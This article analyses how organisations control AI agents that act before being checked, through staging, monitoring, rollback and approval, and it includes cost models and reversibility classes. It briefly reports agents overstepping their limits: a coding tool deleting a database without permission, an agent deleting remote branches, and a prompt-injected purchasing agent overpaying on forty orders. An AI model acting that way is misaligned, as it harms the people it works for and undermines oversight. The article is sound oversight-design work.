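# Staging, monitoring and after-the-fact review as controls on high-stakes but reversible AI actions

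## What it means to let an AI act first and be checked later

Staging, monitoring and after-the-fact review are ways to control an AI system that works without a person's approval for each step. The system works at its own speed, people or other software check the work afterwards or at an agreed point along the way, and someone undoes whatever turns out to be wrong. Software teams handled their own changes this way long before they had AI to make them, and most of the vocabulary comes from those teams.

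The systems concerned are mostly AI agents. An agent is a model, usually a large language model, that can call tools, which are programs that read a file, query a database, send an email or place an order. Given a goal, the model calls one tool after another, taking in each result, until the task is complete or something stops it. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text, and the person who reads it decides what to do next. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), includes "limited human involvement" in its definition of agents. The telecommunications provider One New Zealand, one of the companies described in the briefing, had more than fifty agents in operation in early 2026.

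The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its authority. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to pursue an objective without real-time direction, and authority is its permissions to read, write, communicate or spend. An agent can have a great deal of autonomy and very little authority, and staging depends on that combination.

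### A retailer's agent

Imagine an online retailer that sells 30,000 products and gives an agent two jobs.

One job is to change the price database. The retailer wants to sell in a second currency, so every product needs a second price and the price table needs a new structure. The live shop, with its prices and orders, is production, meaning the systems and data that customers, staff or the public depend on. The agent has no permission to write to production. It works in a staging environment, a separate copy of the shop and its database, where it rewrites the table, calculates the new prices, checks whether product pages load, and fixes what it broke. Promotion moves the finished change from the copy into the live shop. Just before promotion, the retailer stores a snapshot, a saved state of the live database.

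Suppose the agent misplaced the decimal point in the prices of 2,000 products and nobody noticed in staging. Restoring the old prices from the snapshot is what engineers call rollback. Customers who had already paid ten times too much would still need refunds. A refund is a form of compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect nobody can erase. "Reversal" covers both rollback and compensation.

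The agent's other job is to forecast each week how many units of each product will sell. On Thursday at noon, the purchasing system turns these estimates into orders with suppliers. Until then, a bad estimate is just a number in a file and is easy to correct. The orders are binding, so the noon run is the forecast's promotion. After that, the retailer can try to cancel the orders or sell off the surplus at a loss.

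While the agent works, the software around it keeps a log of which tools the model calls, when, with what input and with what result. An engineer could use the log to find the faulty step in the price calculation, but a log alone doesn't alert anyone. Monitoring continuously measures live systems (orders per minute, failed payments, average basket value) and alerts somebody on duty when a figure leaves its normal range. The detection delay is the time between an error and the moment someone able to act learns of it. The reversal window is the time during which reversal still prevents most of the harm. The window for the wrong prices might last until the warehouse ships the first parcels, while the window for the forecast closes at noon on Thursday, or a little later if the supplier agrees.

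### Where a person can check

A person can check the agent's work before each action, at a fixed point partway through, or after the actions take effect.

Under prior approval, the agent stops before each command and waits for the retailer's database engineer to confirm it. The engineer might confirm several hundred commands in an afternoon, most of them harmless because they touch only the copy. Under checkpoint review, the engineer instead reviews the accumulated work just before promotion: the new table, a list of the changed prices and the test results. In after-the-fact review, a person or software examines actions already carried out. For example, a member of staff might check a sample of the new prices in the live shop that same afternoon.

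Requiring approval for every action can slow an AI down and make reviewers less careful. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for Amazon's cloud-computing customers, warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces "rubber-stamp approvals".

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) arranges similar options on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the car industry's levels for self-driving. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers the scale as a draft for discussion. At Level 0 the AI only informs. At Level 1 each action waits for explicit approval. At Level 2 a person approves a plan or a batch, and the agent then makes the dozens of individual changes on its own. At Level 3 the agent acts alone inside set limits, such as expenses of up to $1,000, and refers anything larger to a person. At Level 4 people watch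 for anomalies and step in when something looks wrong. Reavis considers Level 5, at which the system sets its own goals, unfit for any company today.

Reavis's Level 2 resembles checkpoint review, except that the person approves the plan before the agent executes it. The retailer's plan, "Add a second price to every product, using today's exchange rate", is good, and an engineer would approve it. The misplaced decimal point appears only in the result. A reviewer can find it by looking at the staged prices, because the work is already complete but has not yet reached anyone.

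"Acting first" covers two arrangements that have different requirements. In one, the agent acts freely in staging and a person decides whether to promote its changes to production. In the other, the change goes into production, or the forecast becomes an order, before anyone has looked at it, and the organisation relies on monitoring and after-the-fact review to find errors while reversal still helps. The retailer might well choose the first arrangement for its database and the second for its forecasts, since nobody will read 30,000 estimates every Thursday morning.

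### How bad an error would be, and whether anyone can undo it

Organisations generally choose how to check an action by asking how much harm an error would do if left uncorrected and whether anyone can undo it. Answering these questions separately gives four cases.

| | Someone can undo the error in time | Nobody can undo the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | The agent files a kettle under garden furniture | The agent sends a clumsily worded newsletter |
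| **Serious harm** | The agent's wrong prices go live across the shop | The agent publishes customers' home addresses |

The subject here is the lower left cell, where stakes are high but reversal is possible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) opens with a case of this kind. In July 2025, a coding tool made by Replit deleted a database without permission while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using the tool. The loss would have been grave if it had been permanent. Replit's spokesman told IT Brew that saved states of the code made the mistake reversible.

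Whether an action is high-stakes and whether it is reversible are both matters of degree, and the exact test for reversibility takes some care to state. The wrong price on one kettle is trivial, but wrong prices on 2,000 products are serious, and they become more serious with every hour that customers go on ordering. Only high-stakes but reversible actions depend on time in this way. The published addresses do most of their damage the moment someone copies them, and the kettle misfiled among the deckchairs does little damage however long it stays there. The damage from the wrong prices depends almost entirely on how soon somebody notices them.

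### What the published schemes do with this case

The best-known rule for sorting decisions by reversibility predates AI agents. In his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, which Retail Week reproduced, Jeff Bezos separated one-way doors, decisions that are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", from two-way doors, which a company can reverse. He argued that one-way doors call for slow deliberation and wide consultation, while individuals or small groups with good judgment should make two-way decisions quickly. He worried that large companies apply the slow procedure to everything and become sluggish and thoughtlessly averse to risk.

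Read literally, the letter makes the retailer's price change a two-way door, because the snapshot makes it reversible. But the permission to decide quickly seems to assume that a mistake does little harm. In the next year's letter, Bezos asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" His successor Andy Jassy, in the letter for 2024, described a two-way door as one where going back has "few (if any) ramifications". Two thousand wrong prices have ramifications, even if they last an hour. The distinction between doors works well when large harm and irreversibility go together, which they often do, but it doesn't account for decisions that involve one without the other.

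In *Redefining 'human in the loop'* (2025), Tey Bannerman, who works with organisations building AI systems, objects that people use the phrase whenever a human encounters an AI decision, whether or not the human has the authority, time and understanding to change it. Bannerman's accompanying framework, *Beyond 'human in the loop'*, replaces the phrase with sixteen methods of oversight. A reader picks one by combining a goal (speed and volume, quality, compliance or innovation) with a level of stakes (irreversible consequences, high-impact failures, recoverable setbacks or low-stakes outcomes).

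This scale mixes two measures. "Irreversible" and "recoverable" describe whether a failure can be undone, while "high-impact" and "low-stakes" describe how much harm it does. The retailer's wrong prices are both a high-impact failure and a recoverable setback, and the choice of label changes the control. For an organisation that wants speed, Bannerman prescribes real-time human monitoring with alerts on anomalies for high-impact failures. For recoverable setbacks, human review of samples and overall patterns is enough. One worked example shows how loosely "recoverable" can be used. It counts personalised marketing emails that go wrong as a recoverable setback because the business recovers, even though they go to millions of people and nobody can unsend them. Bannerman does, sensibly, add a sample check before the emails are sent.

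The MIT CISR briefing by Sebastian and colleagues sorts decisions by two other dimensions, ambiguity (how clearly data determines the answer) and risk. A low-risk decision does little damage if it turns out wrong, and the company can reverse it, while a high-risk one does a lot of damage and tends to be harder to undo. Because risk combines damage with difficulty of reversal, an action with serious but reversible consequences has no category of its own. It counts as high-risk, and its ambiguity then determines the controls. For well-defined high-risk decisions, which the briefing calls "consequential", people set the guardrails in advance, then monitor the agent and handle exceptions. A person leads on the ambiguous ones, which it calls "strategic".

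Converting prices is well defined, so the matrix would allow the retailer's agent to do it under monitoring. One New Zealand does something similar with customer service. Its leaders decided that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer, used that constraint to choose which interactions to automate, and introduced agents to small groups of customers first. The demand forecast is harder to place in the matrix. Its inputs are data, but several answers may be reasonable, and high-risk ambiguous decisions go to people even when the agent could revise them on Wednesday without loss. An organisation can use ambiguity to predict how often mistakes will happen and how much people will argue about them, but ambiguity is a poor guide to whether a mistake can be reversed.

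AWS's guidance is the strictest. One page on agents proposes three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously; medium-risk actions proceed with an operator aware of them; and actions that are high-risk or irreversible need explicit human approval. A high-risk action therefore needs prior approval even if it is easy to reverse. AWS's page on critical decisions sets a similar but more detailed baseline, in which reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. The retailer's supplier orders would fall in that last group. AWS does allow a reviewer to approve a narrowly defined, routine operation once so that later ones can run without review, but it says riskier operations should be either excluded from this arrangement or reconfirmed at intervals.

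The World Economic Forum comes closer to keeping the two questions apart. It advises organisations to begin with workflows in which errors are both low in consequence and reversible, so work in the lower left cell would come later, after practice. For each deployment, it recommends a register of consequential events that records why each event is consequential and, separately, how reversible it is, along with the required checkpoint, the approver and the escalation route. Irreversible actions get stricter limits. Before an agent goes live, the organisation should be able to pause it, revoke its access and revert its work without delay. The playbook does not specify which checkpoint a serious but reversible event should get, and it accepts that at scale some checkpoints may be automatic rules with no person involved.

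Two minor sources treat high-stakes but reversible actions as a distinct case. The software vendor Dataiku has a class for "recoverable but consequential actions", such as cancellable bookings and changes to records that staff can fix with some effort. It asks for a named owner, escalation paths, prepared rollback procedures and monitoring for unusual rates. Chiefmartec's *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, a newsletter piece, treats uncertainty, consequence and reversibility as three factors, and proposes that people can supervise an action less closely when a mistake in it would be easy to detect and undo. Including detection improves on Bezos's doors, because an error that the retailer could reverse in a minute is still a concern if it takes a month to discover.

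None of this guidance is based on a measured comparison of different kinds of check. Sebastian and colleagues drew on thirty interviews at nine companies, and the World Economic Forum on working groups, workshops and interviews, so both record what practitioners find sensible. The sources also disagree less than they appear to. Rewriting a table in staging does little harm if it goes wrong and is easy to undo. The MIT CISR matrix and AWS's three tiers would both allow the agent to do it without approval of each step, though AWS's page on critical decisions, read strictly, would require one reviewer even for that. The high-stakes action is promoting the staged table. AWS would have a person approve it, Sebastian and colleagues would allow it under monitoring if the task is well defined, and Bezos's rule, read literally, would allow it quickly because it is reversible.

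## The argument for checking afterwards, and its arithmetic

The published schemes disagree about whether a person should approve the promotion of the retailer's staged price table. Approval takes an engineer's time and holds up the work. Its value depends on how much harm errors would do if the retailer relied on staging, monitoring and the snapshot instead. Written out in full, the case for doing without approval has six premises:

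1. Someone can reverse the action.
2. Staging keeps most errors out of production.
3. An error that does reach production leaves a record.
4. Someone notices the error within the reversal window.
5. That person acts.
6. The reversal works.

Therefore, prior approval of each action costs more than it saves.

The first and last premises look alike but differ, because an action can be reversible in principle and still be hard to reverse when the time comes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. The retailer's snapshot meets the first requirement. Once a customer has bought a kettle at the wrong price, the third is no longer met and the retailer has to rely on compensation. Restoring the snapshot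 could also erase price corrections that staff made in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that the first premise holds for most agent actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, were irreversible. But this is weak evidence about high-stakes actions, which were a minority in the sample.

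The conclusion doesn't follow from the six premises. They could all be true of an action that costs ten cents to approve, and requiring approval might still be sensible. The argument also needs a premise that puts numbers on the costs.

### Judging the result instead of the proposal

One argument for checking afterwards is that people may judge finished work better than proposed work. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this argument for language-model agents in *GOEX*. In what they call pre-facto validation, a person reads the code or command that a model proposes and decides whether to run it. In post-facto validation, the command runs and the person looks at what it did. They argue that the second task is often much easier because code is notoriously hard to understand by reading. For example, an engineer could easily overlook a misplaced decimal point in a conversion script, but would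 probably notice if the script priced a kettle at $400.

Patil and colleagues compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe. They concede that an audit report may be different, because its reader may need to check the process, and they call their preference "somewhat philosophical". They offer an argument and a software design but no experiment on how well people judge results. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a user study in which people checked an agent's completed work, gives some reason for caution. In one task, the agent had read existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old entries before updating a spreadsheet. Participants were significantly less likely to validate that task correctly than another one.

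Since acting without prior validation is risky, Patil and colleagues add two safeguards, undo and damage confinement. Their software, GoEx, executes the actions that a language model generates and tries to pair each one with a reverse action. For databases, it can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back, which guarantees reversal but slows the system down. Alternatively, the model can write a second command that reverses the first. This lets other users keep working, but the reverse command may itself be wrong, so GoEx first tests both commands on a small mock database. For web services, GoEx records which reverse commands worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong "at most once", though even one error could be too many if the action is high-stakes.

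Damage confinement is for actions that can't be reliably undone. It limits what the agent can access, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues say the limit reflects how much risk the user will tolerate. Someone may accept a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not want a model to have access to their bank account.

Even if results are easier to judge than proposals, reviewers need not wait until the result is in production. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, tested a language model as the approver. When the approver read only the proposed command, the harm rate was 44.1%. When it also had evidence, gathered before execution, of what the command would do, the harm rate fell to 1.0% and the approver blocked no harmless commands. People may not behave like that approver, but the result suggests that the benefit comes from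 seeing the effects, which staging can show before promotion. Patil and colleagues themselves suggest that services offer dry runs, which let a user preview the result before deciding whether to make it final. Their argument therefore supports checkpoint review of staged work at least as well as after-the-fact review in production.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more general reason to treat reversible actions leniently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when a decision-maker could learn more by waiting, acting irreversibly now gives up the chance to use that information, a loss that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses.

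Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to wait, learn and then choose. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that a government can either preserve or convert to farmland. If the government waits and the forest turns out to contain something valuable, such as genetic information, preserving it is worth 320 in the example's units and converting it is worth 140. If the forest turns out to be ordinary, preserving it is worth 60 and converting it is still worth 140. A government that waits can choose the better option in either case, while one that converts the forest immediately can't undo the conversion if the forest turns out to have been valuable.

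A reversible action doesn't use up the choice in this way. The retailer can introduce its new prices, see what happens and go back, so it has less reason to wait until it is certain. But being able to go back is useful only if the retailer learns something. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Similarly, a perfect snapshot is no use to the retailer if no one looks at the live prices.

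Keeping the choice open can also cause harm. The OECD's chapter notes that warming and its damage may increase while governments wait for better climate science. Wrong prices in the live shop can likewise do more damage the longer they stay up, whereas wrong prices in staging do almost none before a reviewer checks them.

### A cost model with invented numbers

Suppose the agent regularly updates the live prices of one brand's products, and the retailer is deciding whether to approve each update or check it afterwards. The values below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

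| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of actions that contain an error | 0.02 |
| a | Share of errors that prior approval stops | 0.7 |
| H | Harm from an error that nobody reverses in time | $50,000 |
| q | Chance that someone reverses an error in time | 0.95 |
| h | Harm per hour until reversal | $200 |
| t | Hours until reversal | 3 |
| r | Cost of the reversal itself | $400 |
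| c | Cost of approving one action | $40 |
| m | Cost per action of checking afterwards | $5 |

With prior approval alone, the expected cost per action is

c + p(1 − a)H = $40 + 0.02 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $340.

The retailer pays for approval every time. Approval misses 30% of the errors, and each missed error does its full harm because there are no later checks.

With checking afterwards alone, the expected cost is

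m + p[q(ht + r) + (1 − q)H] = $5 + 0.02 × (0.95 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $50,000) = $74.

Usually someone reverses an error in time, and the retailer bears three hours of harm plus the cost of reversal, $1,000 in all. One time in twenty, nobody reverses it in time, and the error costs $50,000. Those failures account for $50 of the $74.

The two arrangements cost the same when q is about 0.68, and checking afterwards is cheaper when q is higher. The calculation is more sensitive to q than to modest delays. An extra hour before reversal adds about $3.80 per action, while a fall of one percentage point in q adds $9.80. Delay adds the most cost when it pushes the reversal past the end of the window.

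Other papers give similar formulas. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) weighs the cost of referring decisions to a person against a penalty for errors the agent makes alone. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) solves for the review cost at which automation breaks even, and it includes the value of legitimate transactions that a check wrongly blocks, which the retailer's model leaves out. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a model for deciding how many actions to review, but say that its parameters "are not estimated anywhere". A formula can show which quantities matter, but an organisation still has to estimate their values for its own case.

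### The four links inside q

The value of 0.95 for q was generous. A timely reversal requires four things: the system records the error, someone notices it in time, that person acts, and the reversal works. Suppose their probabilities are 0.98, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, each one given that the earlier steps succeeded. Then

q = 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.75.

None of the four figures looks alarming on its own, but together they let a quarter of errors do their full harm and raise the expected cost of checking afterwards from $74 to about $266. That is still below the $340 for prior approval, but if staff noticed only 80% of recorded errors in time, q would fall to 0.67 and prior approval would be cheaper.

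*Shall We Approve?* tested a system called YoloFS, which let commands run, showed the agent the resulting file changes and left the agent to undo them. In 102 dangerous runs, the agent reversed something in 66. In 33 of the other 36, the harm stood. Overall, 35.3% of the dangerous runs ended in harm, so the main problem was that the agent often didn't attempt a reversal. When it did, the reversal nearly always worked. In another comparison, undoing afterwards left slightly more harm than having no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it. These figures come from an agent checking its own work, and a person with clear responsibility for reversal might do better.

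### When approval is worth adding

The retailer could approve each update beforehand and also check afterwards, so the comparison of $340 with $74 doesn't rule out prior approval. With q back at 0.95, later checks leave an expected loss of $69 per action, apart from the $5 they cost to run. Approval that stops 70% of errors would remove about $48 of that loss, so it is worth adding if it costs less than about $48.

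Approval costs $40 in the example. Using both checks costs about $66 per action, less than the $74 for checking afterwards alone. So with these numbers, all six premises can be broadly true while the conclusion is false. If q is 0.75, the case for adding approval is much stronger, and the retailer should be willing to pay up to about $183 for it.

Staging can make approval not worth its cost. If tests in the staging environment reduced the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, the expected loss after later checks would fall to about $17, and approval would be worth only $12. The argument for doing without approval therefore depends heavily on the second premise. It is also much easier to defend for actions inside staging. If the agent needs 300 commands to build the new price table, approving each at $40 costs $12,000 and prevents hardly any harm. A careful review of the finished table costs only $200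 and comes at the point where an error would start to matter.

The values of a and c can also change. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when the interface showed them the relevant evidence. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people who approve a great many actions become complacent and catch fewer errors than they would by auditing a sample of a well-bounded agent's work. If a fell from 0.7 to 0.3, approval would save only about $21 per action in the retailer's example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in the approval queue. The retailer could test its later checks in the same way, with harmless errors planted in the live shop.

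Software can make a prior check much cheaper than $40. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier to judge actions that its existing rules don't cover. It reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that only about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at all. Anthropic has a similar classifier, designed to stop actions like one in its incident log, where an agent asked to "clean up old branches" of code issued a command to delete them from the remote server. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for fixed, automatic checks before execution because later tests and reviewers can miss silent errors. For example, an instruction to insert text after line 12 will put it in the wrong place without warning if the file has changed. Such checks sometimes refuse valid actions, but this is usually easy to fix.

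### One mistake across many actions

The cost model treats errors as separate events, but an agent that has misunderstood a rule may apply it everywhere. IET EngX, the Institution of Engineering and Technology's online community, gives the example of one wrong decision applied to 5,000 support tickets. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They point out that a clerk who misread the page once would make one bad order.

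Delay is much more expensive when an error repeats. Suppose a faulty rule produces 100 wrong price updates an hour, and each does $200 of harm per hour until it is reversed. After three hours, there are 300 wrong updates that have stood for an average of an hour and a half, doing $90,000 of harm. Reversing them at $400 each costs another $120,000. After six hours, the harm has reached $360,000. Doubling the delay quadruples the harm because there are twice as many errors and they have stood for twice as long on average.

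Many errors at once may be easier to notice than a single error, since 300 wrong prices can shift a sales figure that one wrong price wouldn't. They are also harder to reverse, because a support team that can issue five refunds in a morning may need weeks to issue five thousand.

Darapaneni and colleagues build repetition into their model. If L is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, R the cost of reviewing it and x the share of actions that go unreviewed, the cost per action is

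R(1 − x) + Lx(1 + βx),

where β represents how strongly errors spread. When β is 1.5 and L is 80% of R, the cheapest policy leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed. When L exceeds R, it reviews everything. The retailer's $69 expected loss exceeds its $40 approval cost, so this model would also recommend approval, although it assumes that review stops all the harm.

When the same rule produces every repetition of an action, it makes more sense to review the first than to review them all. If there is a 2% chance that the rule is wrong, and a wrong rule costs $210,000 over three hours even when every reversal works, the expected loss is $4,200. A $40 approval that catches 70% of faulty rules reduces that loss by $2,940. AWS's provision for approving a narrowly defined operation once follows similar logic. IET EngX recommends limits on how many records an agent may change in one run and how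 fast it may act, which reduce the number of errors that can build up before anyone notices.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses the possible spread of harm to decide which repairs to a computer system an AI may make on its own. It gives each action a rollback confidence of 1 − (B/Bmax)(1 − ρ), where B is the number of things the action could affect, or a similar measure of spread, Bmax is the largest B among the candidate actions, and ρ is how easily someone can undo that type of action. An action that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and any other goes to a person. Rolling back a configuration has a ρ of 0.90, so it always runs automatically. A restart has a ρ of 0.10, so it runs automatically only if B is less than about 44% of Bmax. The formula covers only part of q because it has no term for the chance that someone will notice a mistake.

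### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the four probabilities gives an exact result even if the links are not independent, because each probability was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If the retailer had measured each link separately, without that condition, q could lie anywhere between 0.73 and 0.90. It would be highest when failures coincided, because one bad error would then break several links and leave more of the other errors recoverable.

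The cause of an error may also disable the means of correcting it. A faulty database change could corrupt the prices, stop the logging and damage the snapshot. Even if the retailer had measured q accurately on small pricing mistakes, it might have almost no chance of reversing this one. An average q is therefore a poor estimate of q for the errors with the largest H.

Approval and later checks can also miss the same errors. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that multiplying the miss rates of layered security filters assumes the filters fail independently, which isn't true when they use the same family of models or are weak in the same language. In the retailer's case, the $48 value of approval was based on the assumption that it was just as good at catching errors that later checks would miss. Suppose instead that it catches only errors that someone would have reversed anyway. It then saves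 $1,000 per error caught instead of $3,450, and its value falls to $14 per action. Since approval costs $40, it is no longer worth adding. An organisation that wants approval as a backstop should therefore have the approver look for errors that its monitoring can't detect.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

The retailer's model leaves unclear whose losses are included. If the $200 an hour is the retailer's own loss, and customers together lose another $2,000 an hour through overcharging, the true cost of checking afterwards is at least $188 per action instead of $74. Approval would then be worth up to $128. If approval cost $100, a retailer that counted only its own losses would be right, from its own point of view, not to add it, because it would save the retailer only about $48. Economists call losses that fall on others externalities. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that a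 purchasing agent's orders can affect rival suppliers, and sometimes workers' safety, although neither the suppliers nor the workers agreed to let the agent act.

Adding outsiders' losses to H and h corrects the total, but it doesn't settle who may impose the risk. Patil and colleagues set damage confinement according to the user's appetite for risk, which makes sense when the user bears the damage. But if a retailer charges a customer ten times too much for a kettle and the customer's rent payment bounces, the customer had no say in the retailer's choice of q. Waghmare and Sufi note that a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. A refund the next morning may not cover the bank's fee or satisfy the landlord.

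Organisations can reduce this problem by compensating people for consequential losses as well as the original charge, or by requiring approval when outsiders would bear most of the harm. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, a decision with legal effect on a person, which European data protection law restricts, requires human review whatever the review costs.

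## What makes an action reversible

The retailer's cost model assumed that 95% of attempted reversals succeed. Whether that is realistic depends on what counts as success. An engineer can restore the old prices in the database within a minute. It is much harder to return customers, suppliers and colleagues to where they would have been without the mistake, and few actions in production stay reversible in that sense for long.

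### Exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi use the strict test. For them, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back, and no effect on outsiders. A log of every old price meets the first condition, but an agent can't restore the prices from it without write access to the price table.

Because undoing an action requires authority, whether it is reversible depends on who is acting. The database engineer could restore the live prices, but the retailer's agent couldn't, because the restriction that stops it from damaging the live shop also stops it from repairing the shop. Sometimes an actor has both the old version and the authority but can't deliver the repair. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024, for example, left computers unable to start, so they couldn't download the fix.

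Because of the condition about outsiders, whether an action is reversible depends on time. After promotion, the engineer can restore the shop exactly until the first customer loads a page with a wrong price, which may not happen for a few seconds.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples here come from the imaginary retailer.

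| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | The agent reads the price table | Act |
| **R1, restorable** | Writing back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | The agent edits a private draft after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| **R2, compensable** | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | The agent places an order it can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
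| **R3, hard to recover** | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent revokes a warehouse manager's login | Ask every time |
| **R4, irreversible** | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | The agent publishes customers' addresses | Never act alone |

An action's least reversible effect determines its class, and an action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes deliberately leave out severity. An R1 action could be ruinous until it is reversed, so an organisation that let agents take any R1 action freely would still need to ask how much harm an hour's delay in reversing one could do.

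An organisation can improve an action's reversibility class by preparing for it. Waghmare and Sufi rate a general database update as R4, because the tool makes the change permanent before it returns a result and keeps no old value. If the organisation first saves the old values, confirms that the copy exists and has a way to write them back, the same update can count as R1. If the copy fails, the update is R4 again. They don't allow this upgrade for disclosures, because a backup doesn't remove information from the people who have received it.

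### Disagreement about the classes

With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Many of the tools already carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". The researchers converted these labels into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of the results differed from the draft classes. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the labels can't express compensation. For 61 tools, the disagreement affected whether an agent would have to ask before acting. The labels would have let 20 of these run without the approval that the draft classes required, and would have required approval for 41 that the draft classes allowed. Nobody has established which ratings are right, so these figures don't show how often either set is wrong.

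The human check on the draft was weak. One reviewer, co-author Shaad Sufi, rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were higher.

Agreement varied widely by class. The reviewer agreed with the draft on 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but on only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between them. The draft called 31 tools restorable, and the reviewer agreed on only one of them. The reviewer and the draft therefore mostly agreed about which actions were harmless and which were irreversible, but disagreed about the cases where an organisation would most want to rely on reversal.

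One cause of disagreement is whether to count an action's side effects. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically emails everyone invited. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the action's class depends on whether someone can move the meeting back, not on the incidental email. A reviewer who counts the email would give the action a worse class.

It is also unclear whether the classes would save anyone work. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often an agent would have had to ask for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the classes, combined with a rule against leaking data, produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under a rule requiring approval before every write. Saving copies first, so that more actions would count as restorable, removed one request.

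The classes did better than the simple rule on attacks. In the 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, the classes would have required approval for that action every time, compared with 18 times under the simple rule. But the whole improvement came from treating an agent's visits to web pages as possible leaks, which may be a good precaution but has little to do with undoing mistakes.

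### Rollback that destroys later work

Restoring even a perfect snapshot can erase work done after it was taken. Waghmare and Sufi saved a text file, then made an edit to simulate an agent's mistake and, in some tests, a later edit to simulate a colleague's work. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight tests that had one.

Another method tested was a three-way merge, which compares the saved version of a file, the agent's version and the current one. When a colleague had changed a different paragraph from the agent, the merge removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file alone. A simpler guard, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, left the file alone in both cases. This preserved the colleague's work but also left the agent's mistake in place, and a person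 would still have to fix it.

The retailer would be safer resetting only the prices that still have the agent's wrong value than restoring the whole price table. Waghmare and Sufi tried this method on a small database, where it restored the row the agent had changed and kept later edits to other rows. If someone had since corrected the same row, the method left that correction in place.

They found subtler failures in Git, which most programmers use to keep versions of their code. Undoing an agent's commit (a saved set of changes) usually worked. But if the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the documented undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was pending. If a colleague had committed after the agent, a command to undo the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was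 still on the disk.

In another database test, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the database to its original state, but also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. An engineer who compared the original and restored databases would have found no difference and missed the lost row. Recovery tests therefore need to check separately that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

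Waghmare and Sufi used a few small, made-up files and databases, chose scenarios to expose weaknesses, and never tested two people writing at the same time. Their tests show that ordinary undo commands can fail in these ways, but don't measure how often they do.

### Compensation and sagas

When nobody can restore the earlier state, an organisation has to compensate for the action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard method, the saga, to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. A saga divides a long job into steps that take effect one at a time, each paired with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

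DZone, a website for programmers, gives the example of a holiday-booking system that books a flight, after which the hotel turns out to be full. The software can't erase the booking from the airline's system, but it can cancel it. The traveller may have to pay a cancellation fee, and the airline will have a record of the booking and the cancellation. A designer can reduce such losses by leaving the steps that are hardest to compensate for until last, which here means checking for a hotel room before paying for the flight.

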